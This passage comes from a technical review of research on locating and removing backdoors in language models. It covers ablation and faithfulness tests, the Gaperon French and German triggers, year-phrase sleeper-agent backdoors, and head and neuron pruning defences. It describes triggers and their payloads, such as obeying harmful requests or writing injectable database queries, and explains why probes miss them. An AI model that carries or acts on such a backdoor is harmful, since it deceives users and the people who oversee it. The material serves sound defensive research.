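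Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the heads that write the answer in GPT-2's name-completion task. Removing the three main ones lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. An attribution pass on the intact model can miss such backups because they do almost nothing until the main heads are gone. The researchers therefore score each head $u$ by how much its effect grows once the main set $S$ is missing:

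$$\text{growth}(u)=E(u\mid S\text{ removed})-E(u\mid S\text{ present})$$

where $E$ is the size of the change in output when $u$ is ablated. This score ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method. With other sets of three heads in place of $S$, chosen to do similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. Adding the heads it found to the circuit cut its measured incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the method would take about 1,570 runs per prompt.

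Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair involves no backup switching on. They gradually changed the signal in one or two important neurons, from its normal value ($\lambda=1$) through the midpoint between true and false statements ($\lambda=0$) to the opposite value ($\lambda=-1$). The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

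$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and in 52 the slope was negative. The researchers call these 52 counterweights because they counteract the signal even in the intact model. If a head raises $M$ by 3 and a counterweight responds to the same signal by lowering $M$ by 1, ablating the head removes both effects. $M$ then falls by 2 rather than 3, so a third of the loss seems to have been repaired.

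The distinction matters for removing a backdoor because a backup that carries the year itself can produce the payload without the head, whereas the counterweight in this example only makes the head look less important. Even if ablating the proposed circuit reduces the attack success rate to zero on the test prompts, the investigator should therefore search the remaining components again, because other prompts may activate a backup.

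### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested the best-known circuit for GPT-2's name-completion task, which originally scored 87% for faithfulness. They varied whether they ablated components or connections, which replacement values they used, and whether they ablated every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on most prompts.

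A high faithfulness score isn't necessarily good. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit scored 3.48, meaning its preference was more than three times as strong as the full model's. A circuit can score this high by leaving out components that oppose the answer.

Some of the disagreement arises because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose program they knew. One of its connections carries only the positions of tokens. Replacing that connection's activity with activity from another prompt changes nothing, since the positions are the same, but zeroing it breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. An engineer who wants to remove only the trigger's effect needs the circuit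 found by substituting activity from a 2023 prompt.

The choice of prompts also matters. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found only on short database functions could similarly fail on longer programs.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

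Even with the ablation and the prompts fixed, more than one circuit may explain the behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 worked perfectly. Each of these had an average of 536 valid interpretations as a series of logic gates. Larger networks had more explanations, while training a network on several tasks reduced the number.

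Pretrained language models show the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that overlap as little as possible. They found two that each completed names with 100% accuracy on its own. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Removing one left nearly all of the other in place, but accuracy fell to about 46%, so the other didn't make up for the loss. Perhaps the shared connections are essential, or the rest of the network interferes. A circuit's ability to do the task alone is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an engineer disables part of a working model.

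Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Patching the full group changed the model's preferred answer on 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 for Gemma-3-1B. On 3, 7 and 7 of these questions, respectively, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer too. Such pairs of subsets were more common when the model was less confident, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

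Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation's uniqueness matters if the explanation is useful for prediction or control. Uniqueness may not matter for monitoring a backdoor, since one reliable detector is enough. But alternative circuits matter a great deal when removing the backdoor, because any circuit left intact could still produce the payload.

### When there is nothing separate to cut out

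A backdoor may also have no components of its own. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites growing evidence that language models reuse components across tasks. The language-switching trigger that Antoun and colleagues studied appears to reuse components the model ordinarily uses for language.

Suppose a code model has a head that copies years to the position where a string begins, and a neuron that opens a format string when its input exceeds 0.5. The model uses the connection between them for ordinary file names such as `f"report_{year}"`. Before fine-tuning, the year 2024 adds 0.2 to the neuron's input, which is enough only if the surrounding code also favors a format string. Poisoned training raises that contribution to 0.6, so 2024 alone is enough to open a format string in a database query.

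The head and the neuron detect the trigger, and they are necessary and sufficient for the payload. They could also be complete and minimal. But they fail the specificity test, because removing either one makes the model worse at ordinary code. Even cutting the connection between them would remove the 0.2 that the model used for file names. The backdoor is the extra 0.4, so the repair is to lower a weight rather than delete a component. An engineer who has the base model can look up the old value, but one who doesn't would have to estimate how strongly a normal model should respond to the year.

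## A language-switching trigger traced from input to output

In three studies published in 2026, researchers at the French institute Inria traced a backdoor through the Gaperon family of models. Its triggers make the models continue English text in French or German. The backdoor is harmless and unrelated to code, and its makers planted it during pre-training instead of fine-tuning. It is much easier to measure than an injectable query, because the next token usually shows which language the output will be in. The researchers could therefore apply most of the tests described so far to one backdoor.

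### Two triggers in three sizes of model

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, trained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters (later studies call the smallest 1B). The training data included 25,600 poisoned samples each for French and German. Each sample starts in English and switches to French or German after that language's trigger, a fixed sequence of three Latin words. The models saw each sample once among 2 to 4 trillion tokens. On new English documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger worked almost as well, although German made up less than 1% of the training text.

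The poisoned samples were scattered throughout pre-training, so there is no clean base model to compare with. All the evidence comes from comparing prompts and from changing activity within the backdoored models.

### Assembling the trigger

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8B model, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. Their output score compares a set $F$ of French tokens with a set $E$ of English ones:

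$$M=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t\in F}\text{logit}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E}\text{logit}(t)$$

The median score was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

The trigger is nine tokens long and comes at the end of the prompt, so the model predicts the next token from the position of the last trigger token. Restoring the triggered activations at all nine positions recovers almost the whole effect from layer 0 onwards, since this amounts to putting the trigger back. Restoring only the last position does little in the earliest layers, but recovery rises steeply around layers 4 and 5. The researchers conclude that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 move information from the earlier trigger tokens to the last one.

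These heads seem to assemble each word from its tokens before combining the words. Of the five other ways to order the three words, four still work at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal works 70% of the time. When the nine tokens were scrambled across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% of triggered prompts. This is a strong control because both kinds of prompt contain exactly the same tokens, so a component that responds to a single token would respond to both.

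The researchers then patched the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time. No head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. With scrambled tokens, all 128 effects were close to zero.

These patches test only whether a head is sufficient, so a head with a small effect may still be necessary. A head that helps assemble one Latin word may do little until the heads for the other words are restored too, as in the AND arrangement that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. Removing heads one at a time from triggered runs would distinguish those that matter only in combination from those that matter little.

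### When noise changes the answer

In most of these patching experiments, Kulumba and colleagues created the run without the trigger by replacing the vectors of the trigger tokens with random noise. They read ten of the resulting outputs, and six were degenerate text, with repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words, such as "the" and "of", in place of the trigger.

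From layer 7 onwards, the two methods gave recovery figures within about three percentage points of each other. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words. Part of this difference comes from the starting point, since the median score without the trigger was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with words. Going by these medians, a patched output that counts as 1% recovery against noise would count as about 20% against words. The rest must come from what the patched model did. Kulumba and colleagues explain that the heads in layers 4 to 7 were still reading noise at the other trigger positions, so they couldn't use the restored activity. Zhang and Nanda saw a similar distortion in GPT-2, where noise made a helpful head in the first layer look harmful.

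Noise seems to make the trigger look as if it forms in a later layer than it does. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* supports the earlier layer. Its comparison runs used ten fake triggers for each language, each made of Latin words and matching the real trigger's token count. In the 8B model, the trigger's signal had settled at the last trigger token within about four layers, the first 12.5% of the model's depth. In the deeper 24B model, this took four to seven layers.

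The 3% ceiling for single heads comes from runs with noise, in the layers where noise distorts results most. It is good evidence that no head dominates, but the exact percentages could change with a better comparison.

### Through the middle layers

Between layers 8 and 30, no MLP strengthens the signal by itself. Restoring the triggered output of any one of them moves the score slightly away from French, probably because that output doesn't fit the untriggered activity around it. The last position must still carry the signal through these layers, because replacing its activity at any one of them removes almost all of the trigger's effect.

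Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of French and English sentences with the same meaning. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and as French only at the very end. The researchers conclude that the trigger's signal travels in directions perpendicular to the one that represents French.

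The probes clearly failed, but the geometric explanation for their failure is less certain. The researchers also subtracted the English activity from the French activity for each sentence pair. If the model had a stable direction for French, these differences would point roughly the same way, but they did so only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, the differences varied so much in direction that, as the researchers acknowledge, there was no stable direction for the signal to be perpendicular to.

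Attention in layer 17 may also contribute. Restoring its triggered output recovered 22% of the effect on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across prompts. Switching off that layer's attention did not reliably stop the trigger from working. However, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* independently found a head in layer 17 among the most important for both the French and the German trigger.

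### Is the last position a bottleneck?

Kulumba and colleagues describe the circuit as a pipeline through a single position. Their main evidence is that replacing the activity at the last position removes the trigger's effect at every layer. With ordinary words as the replacement, about 95% of the effect disappears. With noise, the reduction exceeds 100% because the score falls below that of the untriggered run.

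Much of this result was inevitable, because replacing the last position's activity in a late layer nearly replaces the answer, as in the patching sweeps on Python functions. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found the same strong late effects when they traced how a model recalls facts, and called them "unsurprising". They were more interested in strong middle-layer effects earlier in the prompt, at the last token of the subject's name. Patching the earliest layers in Gaperon is no better a test, because the last position holds part of the trigger.

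The middle layers are more informative. After a replacement at layer 15, later heads could still read the other eight trigger tokens and rebuild the signal, but they don't rebuild enough to matter, so the model has no effective backup at those positions. The last position is therefore necessary, but the others may be too. The researchers corrupted those positions directly only from layer 28 onwards, when heads in just four layers could still read them.

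Another of their experiments suggests that the trigger tokens matter beyond the early layers. The researchers stopped attention heads from reading those tokens in a chosen range of layers. Blocking only the last few layers had no effect, but the trigger weakened gradually as they extended the range back to layer 17. When they blocked one layer at a time, layers 0 and 17 mattered most. The last position therefore carries most of the signal after the early layers, but the model may still read some of it from the trigger tokens in the middle layers.

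### Borrowing the machinery for French

The model converts the trigger signal into French output mainly in the last layer. Restoring the triggered output of that layer's MLP recovered 62% of the effect, about three times as much as any other single component. The restored output reflects everything that earlier layers passed to the MLP, so those layers may detect the trigger instead.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* tested whether the components that produce triggered French also produce ordinary French. The researchers took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They then ran two patching experiments on every attention head:

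- To find trigger heads, they averaged each head's activity over prompts with the real trigger and inserted the average into runs with a fake one.
- To find language heads, they used no triggers. They averaged each head's activity over prompts with a French context and inserted the average into runs with an English one, and did the same for the other languages.

Both experiments measured how much more likely the first token of the translated continuation became. The researchers then compared the ten strongest heads from each. If the two lists share $X$ heads, their Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads, is

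$$J=\frac{X}{20-X}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and two languages, meaning the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. In the 8B model, they shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from its 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. Many of the same language heads were also important for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the heads are not a by-product of the poisoning.

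The shared heads also produce similar outputs in both settings. For the head with the strongest overlap, the average output after a language's trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80 with the average output in ordinary text in that language, except for French in the smallest model (0.13). Outputs for different languages were much less similar.

This is good evidence of reuse near the output, but it reveals little about how the model recognises the trigger. Both experiments tend to pick out heads that help begin a French or German continuation. The three clearest shared heads for French in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, long after the early heads have assembled the trigger. Each early head has such a small effect that it would be unlikely to make a top-ten list.

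The researchers compared how well the models predicted the continuation after removing the shared heads and after removing random heads. With or without the trigger, removing the shared heads made German predictions worse in all three models but hardly changed French predictions in the two larger models (8B and 24B). The researchers suggest that extensive training on French gave these two models other ways to produce it.

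An unlearning experiment also suggests that the two triggers share internal components. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained Gaperon-8B to ignore one trigger by showing it that trigger followed by ordinary English. Removing either language trigger also removed the other, and weakened a backdoor that the researchers had added after pre-training to force lowercase text. In their main demonstration, on Llama-3.1-8B, training on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so forgetting doesn't explain the effect.

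All of the triggers in that study consisted of three unusual words, so the models might have learned to ignore such sequences, as the researchers acknowledge. But this can't be the whole explanation unless fixed sentences are much harder to unlearn, because the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence had the same kind of trigger and mostly survived the removal of the others. Bouger and colleagues also found that a removal transferred better when it changed each head and MLP by amounts similar to those in the other backdoor's own removal (rank correlation 0.72 in Gaperon-8B). This comparison ignores the direction of each change, so it is only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism.

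### Features that detect and features that control

Attention heads and MLPs have many functions, so disabling the ones in this circuit could also impair the model's ordinary French. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller components. Their main experiments used autoencoders trained on text that included the trigger in about 1% of examples. They trained separate autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, then ranked the features by how well they distinguished the last trigger token from tokens in translation requests and ordinary training text.

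To test necessity, they passed the model's activity through the autoencoder with the ten best candidates set to zero. An autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect and can stop the backdoor by itself, so they counted a result only if the full reconstruction still produced the target language at least half the time. To test sufficiency, they steered untriggered prompts by adding

$$\alpha\,m_j\,d_j$$

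to the activity, where $d_j$ is feature $j$'s direction, $m_j$ is roughly its highest activity on untriggered prompts, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0.5 to 4. Both tests used 100 prompts and checked the language of up to 64 generated tokens.

The table shows six of their runs at layer 15 of the 8B model. Each row comes from a single autoencoder. The "before" column gives the share of triggered outputs in the target language after full reconstruction, and the "after" column gives that share with the candidate features set to zero.

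| Trigger | Where the features are | Best F1 | Before | After | Best steering result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | Attention output | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| French | MLP output | 1.000 | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| German | Attention output | 1.000 | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| German | MLP output | 1.000 | 94% | 90% | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 92% | 0% | 0% |

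Every row contains an almost perfect detector, but only the residual-stream features can be used to change the model's behaviour. After the French ablation, 89% of the outputs were in English, so the intervention mostly restored normal behaviour instead of producing nonsense.

The timing of the circuit probably explains much of the difference. By layer 15, the early heads have written the trigger's signal into the residual stream. An attention module at that layer can respond to the signal perfectly, but removing its response leaves the original signal in place. The 8B experiments on attention and MLP outputs covered only layers 15 and 26, so they don't rule out attention features with a causal effect in layers 3 to 7, where the heads assemble the trigger.

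Finding a feature that controlled the switch to French also depended on the autoencoder. Antoun and colleagues trained four autoencoders of the same general design on the residual stream at this layer. With two of them, reconstruction alone eliminated triggered French, although their best features had an F1 of 1.0. Ablation with the third, which had a larger dictionary, reduced French from 89% to 28%, but steering with it produced only 4% French. With a different type of autoencoder, the largest reduction in French at layer 15 was six percentage points. The drop from 82% to 3% was the best result of a search, and an investigator with one autoencoder could easily miss it.

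Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, found a similar division in models without a backdoor. Features whose effect on the output matched the tokens they promoted steered the model much better than features that only responded to matching input. Choosing features by how well they recognise a trigger therefore tends to select ones that steer poorly.

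### Why German was easy to stop and hard to start

Antoun and colleagues could suppress triggered German completely at layer 15, but steering with the same candidates never produced German there. Across the layers of the 8B model, steering reached 54% for French and at most 1% for German. They suggest that the model had seen too little German for one feature to start German output.

Lack of German can't be the full reason, because autoencoders trained without any trigger text contained a feature that made 93% of untriggered prompts continue in German. The choice of features may be more important. In the residual-stream autoencoder with the best French result, the same feature was the top detector for both triggers. A feature that responds equally to both can't determine which of the two languages the model writes. Removing it could still stop German if the rest of the circuit depends on a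 signal that some trigger is present.

Shared detectors were more common in the larger model. Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both triggers well in 13 of the 27 comparable layers of the 8B model and in none of the 10 comparable layers of the 1B model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, the overlap between French and German trigger heads was also greater in the larger models, with Jaccard indices of 0.33 and 0.43, compared with 0.18 in the smallest.

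### French features that don't control French

At layer 31, after the last MLP, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity in the test data came from the trigger. It mostly promoted common French function words. Setting it and the other two candidates to zero raised the share of French outputs from 71% to 77%, which could be chance. Steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time.

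These features are the basis for Antoun and colleagues' warning, mentioned earlier, about gradient-based attribution in late layers. Two of the three ranked among the top 20 on 92% of prompts, and the third on 68%. Many other features probably also help produce French once the model has switched to it, which would explain why removing these three makes no difference.

### Hidden from one classifier, obvious to another

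Kulumba and colleagues warn that a defence looking for signs of French in the middle layers would miss this backdoor, but Antoun and colleagues detected it almost perfectly in the same model. The results are compatible because the two groups trained or selected their detectors to recognise different things.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is +1 for French text and −1 for English, and the second is 3 after a trigger and 0 otherwise. A triggered English prompt gives $(-1, 3)$. A probe trained on ordinary French and English learns to use the first unit, so it classifies the prompt as English. A search for units that separate triggered from untriggered prompts finds the second unit. If the last MLP raises the scores of French words when the second unit is active, the model writes French even though the language probe did not detect the trigger's effect.

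The features also detected the trigger in the layers where the language probes failed. At layer 26, the best F1 for the French trigger was 0.87 with one type of autoencoder and 0.96 with another when they were trained on text enriched with triggers. When they were trained on the ordinary mixture, in which about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger, the best scores were 0.30 and 0.13.

In the running example, a probe for insecure code could find nothing unusual until the model is about to write the query, while a probe for the year succeeds much earlier. A negative result from the insecure-code probe would therefore not show that the model is safe.

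### What could carry over to code

Antoun and colleagues expect the components' roles to transfer better than their layers or positions. A code backdoor also needs components that recognise the trigger, carry its signal and turn it into output. This follows largely from how a transformer works, so it is more useful to know that different components can fill these roles.

Backdoors in code models could plausibly reuse existing components too. Kumar's base model already wrote injectable queries about half the time, so a backdoor would only have to redirect an existing ability. But *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* leaves open whether harmful backdoors work this way, and the detailed circuit comes from one trigger in one model. Kulumba and colleagues also tried the German trigger, but the patching results for it were too noisy to interpret.

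The layers and positions depend heavily on the Gaperon setting. Its trigger ends where the model starts to write, so the assembled signal can stay at one position until it reaches the output. In the running example, attention heads have to carry the year across many tokens to the query. A year also needs less assembly than nine tokens of Latin, although a trigger that combines a year with a coding task needs some. Switching to French raises the scores of a whole vocabulary, but choosing a format string changes one or two tokens, and the model could make that choice well before the last layer. An investigator of a code model should therefore test the year token, the start of the query and the positions between them at every layer, instead of starting from layer 15 and the end of the prompt.

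## Attention heads and neurons in backdoored chat models

Gaperon's triggers were planted during pre-training and cause a harmless switch of language. An attacker who tampers with a released model would more likely use fine-tuning, and most research on fine-tuned backdoors uses chat models that, when triggered, either refuse to help or obey harmful requests. Several groups have searched these models for the attention heads or neurons responsible. Their headline results suggest that about 3% of the heads, or 0.1% of the neurons, produce the whole behaviour. The detailed results support this for only some backdoors, and the trigger most like the one in the running example is among the hardest to locate.

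### Three backdoors in two chat models

Yu and colleagues used LoRA to plant three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one per copy of each model:

- Extra sentences around a news article make the model put it in the wrong category.
- The phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of a prompt makes the model answer any request with a fixed refusal.
- A single word at a random position makes the model obey harmful requests.

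Each copy was trained for 16 passes over 1,000 examples, 100 of which were poisoned. The payload then appeared in responses to 76% to 100% of triggered prompts and to no clean prompts.

The researchers first trained two kinds of probe on each layer's activity at the last token of the prompt. One was a small neural network with 100 hidden units, and the other was a support vector machine, a classifier that here could use curved boundaries. Both used all of a layer's activity, so they couldn't identify which neurons carried the signal. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% from layer 1 onwards. The researchers then tested each probe on layers it had not been trained on. Most probes worked only on neighbouring layers, but those from layer 17 onwards also worked on one another's layers. The researchers conclude that the model gradually turns the trigger's signal into a stable form. However, the probes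 from these later layers may only be detecting that the model is about to refuse.

The clean prompts contained no year, so neither the probes nor the model had to distinguish 2024 from other years. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They used the same phrase as the trigger for obeying harmful requests, then tested parts of it on 50 requests each.

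| Text added to the request | Success in Llama-2-7B | Success in Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Current year: 2024" | 66% | 58% |
| "Current year:" | 58% | 60% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |
| "Cur" | 30% | 22% |

The phrase worked about as well without the year. Even its first three letters sometimes worked, perhaps because the fine-tuning had made both models more willing to obey harmful requests in general. Searching inside these models would probably not find a detector for 2024, because the backdoor hardly depends on that year. Kumar avoids this problem by including 2023 prompts with safe answers in the training data.

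### Removing the highest-ranked heads

Yu and colleagues ranked the heads with the sufficiency test described earlier. They averaged each head's output at the last token over 96 triggered prompts, inserted this average, $\bar a_j$, into clean runs, and measured the rise in the payload's length-normalised probability. Most heads had almost no effect. In Llama with the year phrase, one head in layer 30 of 32 raised the probability of the refusal by about 20% per token. A head so close to the output may help produce refusals in general. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* similarly found ordinary language heads among Gaperon's top trigger heads.

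The researchers then set the highest-ranked heads to zero on triggered prompts. The table gives the attack success rate as they removed more heads.

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, wrong news category | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama, year phrase and refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama, harmful requests | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
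| Qwen, wrong news category | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen, year phrase and refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen, harmful requests | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the heads is enough to cut the attack success rate by over 90%. A later version of the paper, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the claim. Removing 32 heads (3% of Llama's 1,024 and 4% of Qwen's 784) cut success by over 90% in two of the six cases, both in Llama. The average cut was 54%. Of the three triggers, the closest to the one in the running example is the year phrase, which comes from Anthropic's sleeper agents. For that trigger, the cut was 30% in Llama and 9% in Qwen, where removing 32 heads worked less well than removing 16.

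The ranking may partly explain the weak results. It tests whether one head is enough to make the payload more likely, while the ablation tests whether the backdoor depends on the heads. If many heads carry the same signal, each can rank highly and removing a few will change little. Success on the news backdoor in Llama fell from 95% with eight heads ablated to 29% with sixteen, as we would expect if several heads could do the same job. The search also left out the MLPs, so any part of the backdoor there would survive the ablation.

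### A vector that works better than its parts

Yu and colleagues next added up the average outputs of the same 32 heads to make what they call a backdoor vector. They added it to the residual stream at the last prompt token, in one layer, or subtracted it there:

$$v=\sum_{j\in T}\bar a_j,\qquad h\leftarrow h\pm v$$

where $T$ is the set of 32 heads. With the best layer for each case, subtracting the vector lowered the success of the year phrase from 100% to 4.7% in Llama and to 25.0% in Qwen. Adding it to clean prompts produced the fixed refusal 66% of the time in Llama and 48% in Qwen. Vectors made from 32 random heads had little effect in either direction. The vector wasn't better in every case, however. For harmful requests in Qwen, subtracting it left success at 55.9%, compared with 54.3% after removing the heads.

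Subtracting the heads' average output at layer 16 probably works much better than removing the heads because it changes the input to the layers that follow. Every module adds its output to the residual stream, so both interventions take roughly the same amount out of the final sum. But subtracting the vector at layer 16 also takes away the output of heads in later layers before those heads have written it, so the layers in between work from a state that removing the heads would not produce. The researchers found that changing the stream after layer 27 had a negligible effect, although it altered the final sum by the same vector, which supports this explanation.

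Suppose the model refuses when a signal at layer 16 exceeds 2. In a triggered run the signal is 5, with 1 from the selected heads and 4 from other components. Removing the selected heads leaves 4, so the model still refuses. The vector also includes 3 from selected heads in later layers, so subtracting it removes 4 and leaves 1. This stops the backdoor, even though the selected heads contributed only a fifth of the signal at layer 16.

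In this example, the heads can be used to find the direction of the signal, but they are not its main source. The vector is good evidence that a direction in the early or middle layers can control the backdoor. It doesn't show that the 32 heads are the backdoor's circuit, and the weak ablation results for the year phrase suggest they are not. Engineers may be able to suppress this backdoor by changing the residual stream even if they can't find a few heads to delete.

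The vector may not be specific to the backdoor either. It contains the heads' average output on triggered prompts, without subtracting their output on clean prompts. Chat models can already refuse requests, so adding the vector may push any such model towards refusing. Adding it to the model as it was before fine-tuning would test this.

### The answer depends on where the search looks

In an earlier study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) found evidence that MLPs mattered more to a backdoor than attention modules did. They fine-tuned the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium to write toxic text after a three-word trigger phrase. They measured the backdoor's success by the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the output, which was 0.29 for the intact model. They then replaced whole modules with their average outputs.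 Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered success to between 0.13 and 0.19, while replacing an attention module in layers 2 to 8 never lowered it below 0.23. Replacing the MLPs in both layers 2 and 3 lowered it to 0.12, only slightly below the result for layer 3 alone.

To check the location, they put a much simpler module in place of each of those two MLPs:

$$f(h)=\sigma_1(a_1\cdot h)\,a_1+\sigma_2(a_2\cdot h)\,a_2$$

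The original MLP's output varies most along the directions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the researchers choose the factors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. With different factors, success rose to 0.19 or fell to 0.07. The replacements could therefore restore part of the backdoor, but because the researchers had tuned them to do so, this is weak evidence about how the original MLPs worked.

They also repeated the poisoned fine-tuning with some weights frozen. Freezing a single MLP in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22 lowered the backdoor's success to between 0.12 and 0.14. But in the backdoored model trained without freezing, replacing modules after layer 8 had made no significant difference. Freezing an MLP can therefore hinder a backdoor that doesn't otherwise depend on that layer, so the success of this defence is weak evidence of where the backdoor is.

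In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer fine-tuned only the attention weights of Qwen2.5-3B, which limited where the backdoor could be. They trained a clean model, a model with a one-token trigger and a model with a five-token trigger. Both triggers produced the same hostile sentence, and both poisoned datasets had the trigger in the same 5% of examples. They then copied head outputs from the clean model into each poisoned one, starting with the heads that had the largest effect when copied individually. They stopped when the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the patched model's output probabilities and the clean model's fell below 10.

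The model with the one-token trigger needed about 24 heads, and the model with the longer trigger needed about 31. The researchers take this as a sign that longer triggers involve more of the network. That is plausible, since attention heads have to combine the tokens of a longer trigger. The clean model is also a better control than most studies have. But the comparison uses one example conversation and one model per trigger, so a difference of seven heads could easily come from the random seed.

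Li and colleagues looked for the backdoor in MLP neurons. Their method, DeCNIP, does not need to know the trigger:

1. Search for a three-token string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones.
2. Record each neuron's average activity on harmful requests with that string ($A_{\text{trig}}$) and its average over harmful and harmless requests without it ($A_{\text{norm}}$).
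3. Select the neurons whose activity rises by more than a fixed amount and a fixed proportion, along with some whose activity changes sign.
4. Multiply the selected neurons' weights by a small factor $\alpha$.

When both averages are positive, the rule in the third step is

$$A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{norm}}>\eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{norm}}}{A_{\text{norm}}}>\lambda$$

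where $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are thresholds set for each model. The method selected about 0.1% of neurons. Across five chat models and four ways of planting a backdoor, one of which used the year phrase, the average success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.9%. In Llama-2-70B it fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The treated models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks, including the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark.

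These results are much stronger than those from removing heads, but they don't show that the neurons are used only by the backdoor. When Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ close to zero, the models' programming and conversation scores collapsed, so the selected neurons must also contribute substantially to normal behavior. The method succeeds by weakening these neurons instead of removing them.

The neurons may not be specific to the trigger either. Most of the strings that the search found were gibberish unrelated to the real trigger, yet worked almost as well. The search is based on a method for finding strings that make ordinary models obey harmful requests, so it may have found a general weakness of the models. All four backdoors also had the same payload, obeying harmful requests, so neurons that affect whether a model obeys would pass the selection test without responding to any particular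 trigger. Ordinary safety fine-tuning, which doesn't locate anything, lowered success to about 3% or less on three of the five models.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) learns which components to remove. It gives each head or neuron an on/off switch and adjusts the switches by gradient descent. One set of switches defines a small backdoor circuit, which should produce the payload on triggered prompts. The other defines the rest of the network, which should answer those prompts as if they had no trigger. A penalty keeps the first set small and discourages overlap between the two. Removing a circuit containing 0.42% of the components lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.4% and kept over 99% of the model's general performance.

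This is the best combination of suppression and preserved ability among these results. However, the optimisation rewards finding a set whose removal has that effect. The result shows that removing some small set is enough to disable the backdoor, but a second search could find a different set. Searches over heads and searches over neurons already pick out different components for similar backdoors. Removing these components may interrupt one circuit at different points, or there may be several circuits. Running both searches on the same backdoored model, then removing the components they find separately and together, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

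### One mechanism for many backdoors?

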